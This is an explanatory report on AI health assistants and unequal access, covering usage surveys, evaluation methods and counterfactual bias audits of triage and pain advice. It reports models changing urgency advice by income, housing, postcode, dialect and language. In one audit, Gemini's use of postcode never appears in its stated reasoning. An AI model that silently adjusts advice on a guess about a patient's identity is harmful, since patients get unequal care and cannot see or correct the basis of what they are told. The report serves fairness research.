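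When Focaldata asked British users for their top three reasons for using the assistants, 25% said they were waiting too long for NHS services, and 11% said private alternatives cost too much. A larger group, 39%, had not been sure whether their problem was serious enough to contact a family doctor. These people used the assistant at the first step of getting care, when deciding whether they needed it.

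Gallup also found that 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past, and 18% because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. The first figure is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring discrimination, but a doctor may dismiss a patient because of her race or sex, because the clinic is running late, or because the complaint is minor. Gallup's published results don't break this figure down by race or sex, and they don't show whether the chatbot addressed these patients' concerns better than their providers had. The 21% also covers only people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, so it is not the share of Americans who have felt dismissed.

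### Following up and skipping visits

Most people who consult an assistant still see a clinician. In Gallup's survey, 84% of recent users did. KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or another provider, while 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a professional.

KFF also reports that 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health and not followed up with a professional, about twice the share among older adults. For mental health, the figure was 16%. These are again shares of all young adults, including those who had not used AI. Since 36% of young adults had used AI for physical health, about 58% of those users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. For mental health, 28% had used AI, so about 57% of young users did not follow up, almost the same as the 58% among users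 of all ages. Young people who ask AI about their mental health therefore seem no less likely than older users to see a professional afterwards, but a larger share of young people ask.

Gallup found that information or advice from AI had led 14% of recent American users not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. In Britain, 21% of people who had used AI for health advice said they had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said, while 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek it. The American question covers 30 days and the British one covers any time, so the figures do not show that British users are more easily deterred.

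Skipping a doctor's visit may be good or bad. A person with a cold who stays at home saves a fee and leaves an appointment for someone else, but a person with the early signs of a heart attack may die. King's College London says of its own figure that nobody can tell the two cases apart without clinical oversight. Seeing a doctor after using a chatbot is just as ambiguous. The visit may have been unnecessary, or the patient may have booked it before opening the chatbot, as presumably did some of the 59% of recent users in Gallup's survey who research before seeing a doctor.

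Gallup's 14% figure for skipped visits also leaves out many of the people who matter most for access, because patients can only skip visits they would otherwise have made. Someone who has no doctor and cannot afford one cannot be among the 14%, even if a chatbot wrongly told her that her symptoms were harmless.

Users' judgments are not enough to establish whether the advice helped. In Gallup's survey, 22% of people who had used AI for health said it helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Among recent users, 11% said it had given advice they believed was unsafe. Patients cannot easily tell whether a test was unnecessary, and the 11% figure does not count dangerous advice that sounded sensible to them.

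### What an assistant costs its user

Most of the main assistants have a free version, but paying users often get more. Amazon's $29 visit by message may save money for people who would otherwise have paid far more to see a doctor in person. People who turned to the chatbot because they could not pay at all may get nothing beyond the free conversation.

Products that read medical records are most useful to patients who already have records to connect, even among those with a suitable phone and a data connection. Someone who has not seen a doctor for six years has no recent blood tests for the assistant to explain and would have to type in her history from memory.

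Users also give up some privacy. KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. Pew found that 29% of health users would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, while 26% would be not too or not at all comfortable. Most of the rest would be somewhat comfortable.

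The risk depends on the product. KFF notes that companies commonly train chatbots on users' conversations, although some have promised not to do this with their health products. AARP, an American organisation for older people, wants companies to explain in plain language what the law does and does not require their tools to protect, who owns the data and how long they keep it. Patients also differ in how freely they accept the risk. Someone without a regular doctor to explain a scan may have to choose between uploading the report and not understanding it.

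### People who don't use them

In June 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew that they do not use chatbots for anything. In the British survey, 92% of people aged 25 to 34 had ever used a chatbot, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and older. The true British figures are probably lower, because Focaldata recruited its sample through online panels, which missed people who are never online.

Some people don't know that the tools exist. In the Australian survey of 2024, 15.3% of adults had never heard of ChatGPT, and people aged 65 and older made up 43% of this group but only 22% of the sample. Nearly all adults have probably heard of it by now, but some may not know what it can do. In NORC's first survey, 18% of Americans said they knew nothing at all about how AI creates and shares health information. People with a college degree were more likely to know at least something than those with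 a high school education or less (89% versus 73%). Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), a study done with Google, found that worries about personal data and a lack of training and skills keep some Australians from using such systems.

Other people have considered the tools and decided against them. Pew found that 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited than concerned. A retired teacher who has a good doctor and dislikes chatbots loses little by not using one. But if her clinic replaces its telephone line with an assistant, she is shut out, just like a neighbour who can't afford a phone. Researchers should therefore ask people who don't use an assistant why they don't, and whether they have another way to get care.

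### Collecting the data for one product

National surveys combine many products, so a company or health service has to collect its own data on a particular assistant. Usage logs are a poor place to start because they omit people who never opened the app. They also count accounts, so a daughter who asks about her father's symptoms appears as one young user. The evaluator should instead draw a random sample from everyone the product is meant to serve, such as all patients registered with a group of clinics.

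The sample has to include people who are hard to reach online, because an online survey will tend to overestimate how many people can use an online assistant. Gallup mailed printed questionnaires to panel members without regular internet access, and KFF called and texted prepaid mobile numbers and interviewed people in Spanish as well as English.

The evaluator should first ask whether respondents needed care, since figures such as Pew's 48% and 28% include healthy adults. The evaluator can then ask whether they used the named product within a fixed period, such as the past 30 days, and what for. Users should also be asked what they would have done without it, because the answer determines the right comparison. The questionnaire should also cover income, insurance, disability and language. For health literacy, Ayre and colleagues used a single tested question about visits to a doctor or hospital: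 "how confident are you filling out medical forms by yourself?"

The evaluator can contact the same people a few weeks later to learn what happened next and, with their permission, check their answers against appointment records, because people forget visits and may not know that a provider has cancelled a referral. The follow-up has to include non-users with similar needs as a comparison group.

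Precise estimates for small groups of users require large surveys. In a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error for a proportion p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With KFF's 458 users and p at 0.5, this gives about 4.6 percentage points. KFF reports 6 because it reached some groups more often than others and then weighted the answers, which makes the estimates less precise. To measure a difference between two groups of users to within 10 points, an evaluator needs about 190 users in each. If use of the product matched Pew's figures, that would mean surveying about 690 lower-income adults and 400 upper-income ones. Weighting would increase both numbers. A survey that samples the two groups in equal numbers will therefore produce less precise estimates for lower-income users.

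Every published percentage should come with the group it describes and the number of people who answered. National projections need the same care. Gallup found that 14% of recent users skipped a visit, which West Health projects to roughly 14 million Americans. But West Health also estimates that 66 million Americans have used AI for health at some point, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million, so the percentage is safer to quote.

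## Testing whether the same symptoms get the same advice

Even if every group used an assistant equally, a gap could widen if the assistant gave some people worse advice than others with the same symptoms. Researchers look for this with a counterfactual audit, in which they give a model the same case many times and change only the description of the patient. Economists first used this method on employers, sending identical job applications under names that sounded White or Black and counting the replies. A language model is easier to audit than an employer because a researcher can give it the same case thousands of times, each in a new conversation.

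### How a counterfactual audit works

Researchers begin by writing cases that leave the model something to decide, which is difficult. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, wrote six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh, and at first included the patient's own pain rating. In a trial run, the four models repeated that rating in 61% to 100% of responses, which left little or no room for race to influence the answer. Young and Matthews wanted the models to judge the pain themselves, so they replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room. A case can also be too clear-cut. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tried an abdominal complaint, but every answer recommended emergency care, so the case could not reveal a difference in advice between patients.

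The researchers then make copies of each case that differ only in who the patient is. Young and Matthews used eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added labels to the notes of 352 children's emergency visits and compared the results with those for the same notes without a label. Adding "White" changed the urgency level assigned by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, in 15.9% of cases. Adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed it in 19.0%, a difference of 11 cases. Most of the effect seems to come from adding a label of any kind, so comparing the notes labeled "Non-Hispanic Black" only with unlabeled notes could overstate the effect of race.

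Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different advice, and researchers send each prompt several times. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese models from July 2025, used 19 cases with 32 descriptions each and ran every version 25 times. Researchers can use such repeats to calculate the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the question stays the same. In Young and Matthews's test, two answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B to an identical prompt disagreed about giving a strong opioid 17.9% of the time. When the patient's identity changed, the answers disagreed 19.3% of the time, which is only 1.4 percentage points above the noise floor but could be mistaken for serious bias without that comparison.

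The background rate at which a model changes its answer to the same case varies with the decision. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which one clinical AI agent reversed its decision in 2.2% of repeats about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% of repeats about caution with controlled drugs. Some models are too inconsistent to audit. Aljohani and colleagues dropped a version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases.

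Pairing can remove some of this noise. Many models accept a seed, a number meant to fix their random choices, so researchers can compare two patients on the same case with the same seed. For Gemma 3, this cut the rate of disagreement between identities from 19.3% to 5.7%. But in Young and Matthews's larger study, pairing brought no benefit in half of the configurations that accepted a seed.

Researchers also have to average the answers within each case before testing for a difference, because a hundred answers about one kidney stone are still evidence about one kidney stone. Few cases means weak evidence, however many answers there are. If identity made no difference, each of six cases would be equally likely to lean either way, and all six would lean the same way with a probability of 2/64, or 3.1%. That is the smallest p-value six cases can give in this test. (A p-value is the probability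 of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)

An audit with many groups and outcomes will also find some differences by chance. With a 5% threshold, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The Holm correction sets stricter thresholds to address this. The smallest of m p-values must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. When Young and Matthews used names to signal identity, Gemma 3 rated Hispanic women's pain 0.12 points higher than White men's on a ten-point scale, with a p-value of 0.015. This was one of seven comparisons, so the threshold was 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and the difference was not significant. For very large numbers of tests, researchers often instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences they report.

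A model could pass all these tests by ignoring whatever the researchers add. To rule this out, Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should change the answer. A Qwen model they had trained further on triage cases raised the urgency every time they added that a child was having a seizure.

### How large a difference an audit could miss

Wong's audit shows how to test a difference. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended emergency care in 75.1% of 900 answers to patients from low-income postcodes and 63.7% of 900 answers to patients from high-income ones. The average rate is 69.4%, so:

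z = (0.751 − 0.637) ÷ √(0.694 × 0.306 × (1/900 + 1/900)) ≈ 5.2

A z above 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value as extreme as 5.2 about once in seven million tries. But all 1,800 answers concern one patient with a headache, so we can conclude only that Gemini's answers to that headache differ between these postcodes. We can't tell from this whether its answers would also differ for other symptoms, such as chest pain.

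Smaller differences need many more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups when the underlying rate is p, a researcher needs this many independent answers in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points near a rate of 50% would require about 1,570 answers per group (2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025). Detecting a difference half that size would require four times as many.

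| Independent answers per group | Smallest difference an audit would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |

An audit that finds no significant difference may therefore have been too small to find one. To show that a model treats groups alike, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin too small to matter and check whether the whole range of plausible differences falls inside it. Young and Matthews did this with 50 clinician-written cases from an earlier project, Q-Pain. In 237 of 238 comparisons, pain ratings were equivalent to within a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Their results for opioids were less precise. With their own six cases, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

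### Stated traits, names and postcodes

The simplest way to vary a patient's identity is to state it in the prompt, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". But companies train their models to respond carefully to race, so a model might behave well when the prompt mentions race and differently when it has to infer race. Real patients also rarely describe themselves this way.

A name is more natural, but it carries other information, such as a person's likely age, class and region. Young and Matthews used two names for each identity in their own cases. Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but almost all of the difference came from one White man, Greg Baker. The other patients scored an average of 0.13 points higher than he did, but only 0.01 points higher than the other White man, Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker would have reported a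 bias against White men. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it could be due to chance, but that possibility is also a reason to distrust an audit with one name per group. They cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias.

In June 2026, Wong compared how patients' stated circumstances and postcodes affected the advice they got. The patient always described the same two-week headache, with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. In some versions, the patient also mentioned insurance, work or housing. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of recommending emergency care ranged from 23% for patients who lived in "one of the nicer postcodes" to 73% for those in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from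 63% for patients with private insurance to 100% for uninsured patients. GPT-5.4-mini's rate varied by 13 points, but its lowest and highest rates were both for uninsured patients, one of whom also mentioned working two jobs, so this is poor evidence that it responds to wealth. Wong tested each version only 30 times.

In other versions, the only personal detail the patient gave was a postcode. Wong chose six pairs of areas, such as New York's Upper East Side, where the median household income is $158,677, and the South Bronx, where it is $24,086. Gemini recommended emergency care more often for the poorer area in all six pairs, by 11.4 points on average. Claude's answers did not vary with the postcode. GPT-5.4-mini's answers differed by 2.0 points, but in the expected direction in only two of the six pairs.

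An audit that used only postcodes would have found no problem with Claude, and one that used only stated circumstances would have missed that Gemini used the postcode. This matters more for assistants that read medical records, since a record can contain a patient's name, address and insurance. Reading Gemini's explanations would not have revealed its use of the postcode either, because income, cost and location never appeared in its reasoning across 2,100 answers to patients who gave one.

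### What the audits found

The largest audit is by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. Mount Sinai announced its publication in April 2025 in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* Some of the same researchers tested a newer model in the same way in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a product that patients use rather than the model underneath it.

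| Audit | Models | Date | Cases | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, Soffer and colleagues | Nine, some proprietary and some open | Published April 2025 | 1,000 | Race, housing, income, LGBTQIA+ identity and others |
| Omar and colleagues | GPT-5 | 2025 | 500 | 32 social and demographic labels |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Tested January 2026 | 60 | Race, sex, barriers to care, reassurance from others |
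| Wong | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini | June 2026 | 1 | Insurance, work, housing, postcode |
| Aljohani and colleagues | Ten open models, including GPT-OSS-120B | October 2026 | 352, plus 245 from handbooks | Race, language, insurance, housing and others |
| Young and Matthews | 17, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tested November 2026 | 56 | Race and sex |

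*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 audit by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, which gave each emergency department case 32 different patient descriptions and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. All nine more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

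Some of these patients received more care than the comparison group, but the difference can still be harmful. A gay man with chest pain who is referred for mental health care may conclude that nobody took his pain seriously, as he might with a dismissive doctor. Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found that it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and seemed to do worse on several measures.

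Young and Matthews obtained nearly the opposite result for pain. They collected 58,080 answers from 17 models in 24 configurations, such as with extended reasoning on or off. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Six differences remained significant under the more lenient correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The pain ratings differed by less than a fifth of a point.

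These results compare well with human care. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. But Young and Matthews asked the models to act as physicians and answer in a fixed format, which is very different from a patient asking for advice. In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the reference answer was to offer a low dose, so the test could not show whether a model wrongly gives opioids to patients in some groups.

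The advice varied much more between models than between patients. For the same White man, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. A company that gives free users one model and paying users another could therefore give rich and poor patients different advice, even if each model treats everyone alike, and an audit of a single model cannot detect this.

In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, models assigned children to one of five urgency levels. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Adding any detail to the notes changed the answer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 40.8% of cases and of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 16.0%, though some of the details, such as arrival by ambulance, can be medically relevant. The direction of the changes is more informative than their frequency. Qwen2.5-7B lowered the urgency in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6% when the notes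 included stable housing, but raised it in 15.6% when they included unstable housing or homelessness.

### ChatGPT Health and the replies to its audit

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. Doctors wrote 60 cases and agreed on how urgent each one was. The researchers wrote 16 versions of each case, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as having no insurance or transport, and whether a friend or relative had, for example, said it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

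The assistant under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%), the result that attracted most attention. The relevant comparison for fairness covers all cases that needed care within two days. Among these, it under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers (17.0%) and White patients in 16 of 112 (14.3%). The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for White patients. By the formula above, a comparison of this size would probably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more. The results for sex were identical. Patients who mentioned a barrier to care were under-triaged slightly less often than those who did not, but this difference could also be chance.

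The details of the cases weaken the test further. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, which left little room for race to make a difference, and this case accounts for 28 of the 35 under-triaged answers. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, with laboratory results included, it under-triaged Black patients in four of eight answers and White patients in one of eight. This case accounts for the entire net difference between the races. A gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, and because the researchers asked each version only once, they could not measure how much answers to the same prompt vary. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the audit cannot separate the effect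 of being Black from the effect of mentioning race.

The test could detect large effects. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included a comment from a friend or relative, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Other details had even larger effects. When a patient described thoughts of taking an overdose, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers if the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none if it also contained normal test results.

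OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that it welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model. The fullest published reply is by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, who first posted it in March and later revised it. They point out that the 52% comes from four versions of two illnesses. They put the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed how the models had to answer. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage was:

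- 17% with the original prompt
- 50% when the case was in a patient's words and the model could answer freely
- 21% when the case was in a patient's words and the model had to choose a single letter

Every free answer that counted as a failure recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day, and many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The reply shows that the 52% is not a stable measure of how often such models miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region, so their results do not rule out that it misses emergencies. They also acknowledge that changing the format may have changed the advice as well as its score.

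None of these audits covers the flagship models of late 2026. The closest is a smaller test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues of two leading models from earlier in the year. They gave each model the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases in all 16 original versions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 7 of 16 answers for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when the prompt included a comment from a friend or relative. Ramaswamy's team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

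### Why the audits disagree

Newer models may be less biased, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier work with the Q-Pain cases found differences by race and sex in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which companies had not yet trained to be careful about race, and Young and Matthews found almost none in later models. The retest of GPT-5 does not fit this pattern, because Young and Matthews found no significant difference in GPT-4.1 mini, which is older than GPT-5.

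The choice of task and trait probably matters more. The most extreme result in the 2025 audit concerned mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients, and neither Young and Matthews nor Ramaswamy and colleagues tested that identity. Race is the main trait that most of the audits share, but a model can rate two patients' pain equally and recommend different tests for them. Young and Matthews had found large effects when they swapped the patient's gender in emergency triage cases, with five proprietary models changing between 9.9% and 43.8% of their answers. Those figures need to be compared with each model's noise floor.

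How the question is asked can also create or hide a difference. Young and Matthews describe an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of the 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction. In the same audit, switching from rating applicants to ranking them had effects about as large as those of identity.

Sample size explains some of the remaining conflict. An audit with more than a million answers can detect differences of a point or two, but an audit with 112 answers per group would almost certainly miss them. So the null result for ChatGPT Health does not contradict the earlier findings on race. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the product may have safeguards that general models lack. This is possible, but their sample may also have been too small to detect a difference, and we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

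Together, the audits provide only weak evidence that recent models give worse advice because of race. The evidence that models respond to housing, insurance and income is stronger because it comes from different teams, models and cues. In most of these results, poorer patients received more urgent advice, with at least one exception. An audit by Jarrett and colleagues, which Young and Matthews also cite, compared changes in priority with what later happened to real patients. It found that mentioning homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

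### Telling a model to ignore who the patient is

The simplest remedy is to change the models' instructions. Wong added a sentence telling the models to judge urgency independently of the patient's job, insurance or address, and another telling them to consider the worst plausible cause. Claude's 37-point spread disappeared. Gemini's fell from 50 points to 17, and its gap between postcodes fell from 11.4 points to 5.8. That gap narrowed in five pairs of areas but widened in the San Francisco Bay Area. Because the added instructions also asked for more caution, some of the improvement may have come from the models recommending emergency care to more patients regardless of background.

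Aljohani and colleagues' results suggest that instructions are not enough. They instructed every model in the prompt to disregard race, insurance, housing and similar details, but the models still changed their answers. Further training worked better. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on more than 117,000 triage cases, added details changed 5.3% of its answers, down from 16.0%. The trained model still lowered the urgency in 5.1% of cases when the child came from a well-off neighbourhood, compared with 1.1% when the child came from a deprived one. It also lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when the notes mentioned a busy night or weekend, although crowding does not make a child less ill.

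A developer has to repeat the audit each time they add an instruction or change the model or its settings. Young and Matthews ran a compressed version of Gemma 3 on their own computer and also ran Gemma 3 through a commercial service. The share of Q-Pain answers recommending a high dose differed by about 25 percentage points between the two.

### Whether uninsured patients should get different advice

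Gemini rated the danger of the headache at about 8 out of 10 for every patient who described their circumstances, rich or poor, but the action it recommended differed. Wong suggests that the model treats poorer patients as unlikely to get a follow-up appointment, so it sends them to the one place that will see them. This is a guess based on the direction of the effect, since the explanation never appears in the model's stated reasoning.

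If the guess is right, many doctors would defend what the model is doing. Advice to see a specialist next week is no use to a woman who cannot get an appointment. American emergency departments must by law treat people whether or not they can pay, so a doctor who knows her situation may well send her to hospital today. On this view, giving her the same advice as a patient who can get an appointment would lead to unequal outcomes.

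Wong takes this argument seriously but gives four reasons against the model's behaviour. A postcode describes an area, and the patient may be a well-insured nurse who lives there. The model's answer doesn't mention the adjustment, so she cannot correct it. She asked whether her symptoms were dangerous and got an answer that depended partly on a guess about her money. This headache needs urgent attention whoever has it, so the real failure may be that Gemini recommended the emergency department to only 58% to 72% of patients from rich areas.

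The last reason is the strongest for this case, but it would not apply to a milder complaint. Sending more poor patients to hospital for something a pharmacist could handle might leave them with a large bill and a long wait. The argument about access also depends on the country. In Britain, patients without private insurance can still see a family doctor free of charge, so a model that followed the American pattern there would send people to hospital unnecessarily.

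Wong did not control for the racial makeup of the postcode areas, so Gemini may be responding partly to race. If so, postcode is acting as a proxy for race, and a rule that looks like help for the poor could amount to indirect discrimination.

Much of the dispute goes away if the assistant treats how soon a patient needs care and where she can get it as separate questions. How soon should depend on her symptoms and medical history, while where may reasonably depend on her insurance, transport and working hours, provided that she has mentioned them or the assistant has asked. An assistant could tell every patient with this headache to be seen today, ask whether they can get an appointment, and send those who can't to the emergency department. An auditor could score the two answers separately, requiring the urgency to stay the same for everyone and checking that each patient can use the suggested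 place.

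## Testing whether people can use the advice, whatever their language, education or disability

A counterfactual audit keeps the wording of each case the same, but patients describe the same symptoms in different words. A man with a sudden, violent headache may type "bad headache, what can I take". A nurse with the same headache would probably mention that it began suddenly and that her neck is stiff. A model that treats identical text identically could still give them different advice. Patients also write in different languages, and two people who get the same answer may not be equally able to understand it or act on it.

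### How people do with a model's help

The largest experiment on this problem is by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom one or two invented medical cases and asked what they would do if they had these symptoms at home. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers compared 600 responses from each group with doctors' answers.

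On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, probably because users had left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, though only one said the headache had come on suddenly. The model told one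 to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Users then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users listed, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix either problem, but it might improve the choice of action, which these models got wrong in more than 40% of cases even on their own.

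The experiment provides little evidence about inequality. Bean and colleagues recruited only English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They recorded participants' education and English fluency and tested in a supplement whether these had distorted the results, but the main article gives no separate success rates for less educated or less fluent people.

The models are also old, and a later study suggests that how an assistant runs the conversation matters. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 American users of Google's Fitbit app, most of whom presumably had real symptoms, to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. The researchers counted a version as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the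 one the participant reported from a clinician. The versions that asked questions were 27.6% more accurate on average. Questions should help most when people don't know which symptoms matter, but the researchers did not test whether less educated users gained more.

The researchers did compare accuracy by education and literacy in a separate panel of 1,509 Americans. The model's diagnoses were slightly more accurate for people with advanced degrees and for those confident about finding health information online, but accuracy did not differ by self-rated medical literacy. These small differences are encouraging, but the panel described their symptoms in a semi-structured survey, which prompts people for details they might leave out of a chat. The researchers also scored only the diagnoses and did not measure what people decided to do.

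Some patients have less medical information to give an AI assistant. Ranji points out in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that ChatGPT Health gave more accurate advice in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test when the case included vital signs or laboratory results. Someone with a blood-pressure monitor and a recent blood test could therefore get better advice than someone with neither.

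### Typing errors, tone and dialect

The way people write can change the advice they get, even when they include every relevant fact. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages while trying to keep the medical content the same. They used typing errors and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience of computers, and hesitant wording to imitate anxious patients. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the four models tested suggested managing the problem at home 7% to 9% more often after such changes. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for women.

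*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, complicates the claim that informal writers get less care. It compared five models with ten physicians and found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Rewording often strengthened this tendency. Wording affected the advice in both studies, but in different directions. The studies used different cases and mostly different models, and the second did not test typing errors.

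The second study also checked whether rewording affects doctors. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the average physician. When the patient used colourful language, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. Some of the rewording may have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged across the kinds of rewording, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. This selection of cases favours the physicians, so the models' drops in accuracy are better evidence than the comparison with physicians.

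Dialect can also affect what an assistant finds when it searches for documents before answering. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) took 4,999 health questions in mainstream American English and made three versions of each with features of African American Language. They checked where six search systems ranked the doctor's original answer. A system scored 1 for ranking it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. All six systems scored lower on the rewritten questions, by an average of 0.02 to 0.05.

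Artificial dialect can include sentences that nobody would write, so Tang and colleagues also compared real questions from the two groups. The gaps were mostly larger, at 0.03 to 0.09, but the questions also differed in topic. Translating the African American Language questions into mainstream English did not close the gap. The study measured only the search, and a good model may still give sound advice when the search misses the best document.

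Most evidence about the answers themselves comes from general-knowledge questions. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that older models did worse when the prompt described the user as less educated or less fluent in English, and worst when it described both. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions from one broad exam that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly in standard American English and put them into African American English. The model then got 7.7% of them wrong. This probably overstates the effect of dialect, because the model started at 100%, so any random change of answer counted as a loss.

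### The language of the question

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, a companion to the postcode audit, Wong (2026) described the same headache to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. Wong then added a sentence saying the patient was in the United States. The table shows how often Gemini recommended the emergency room.

| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
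|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

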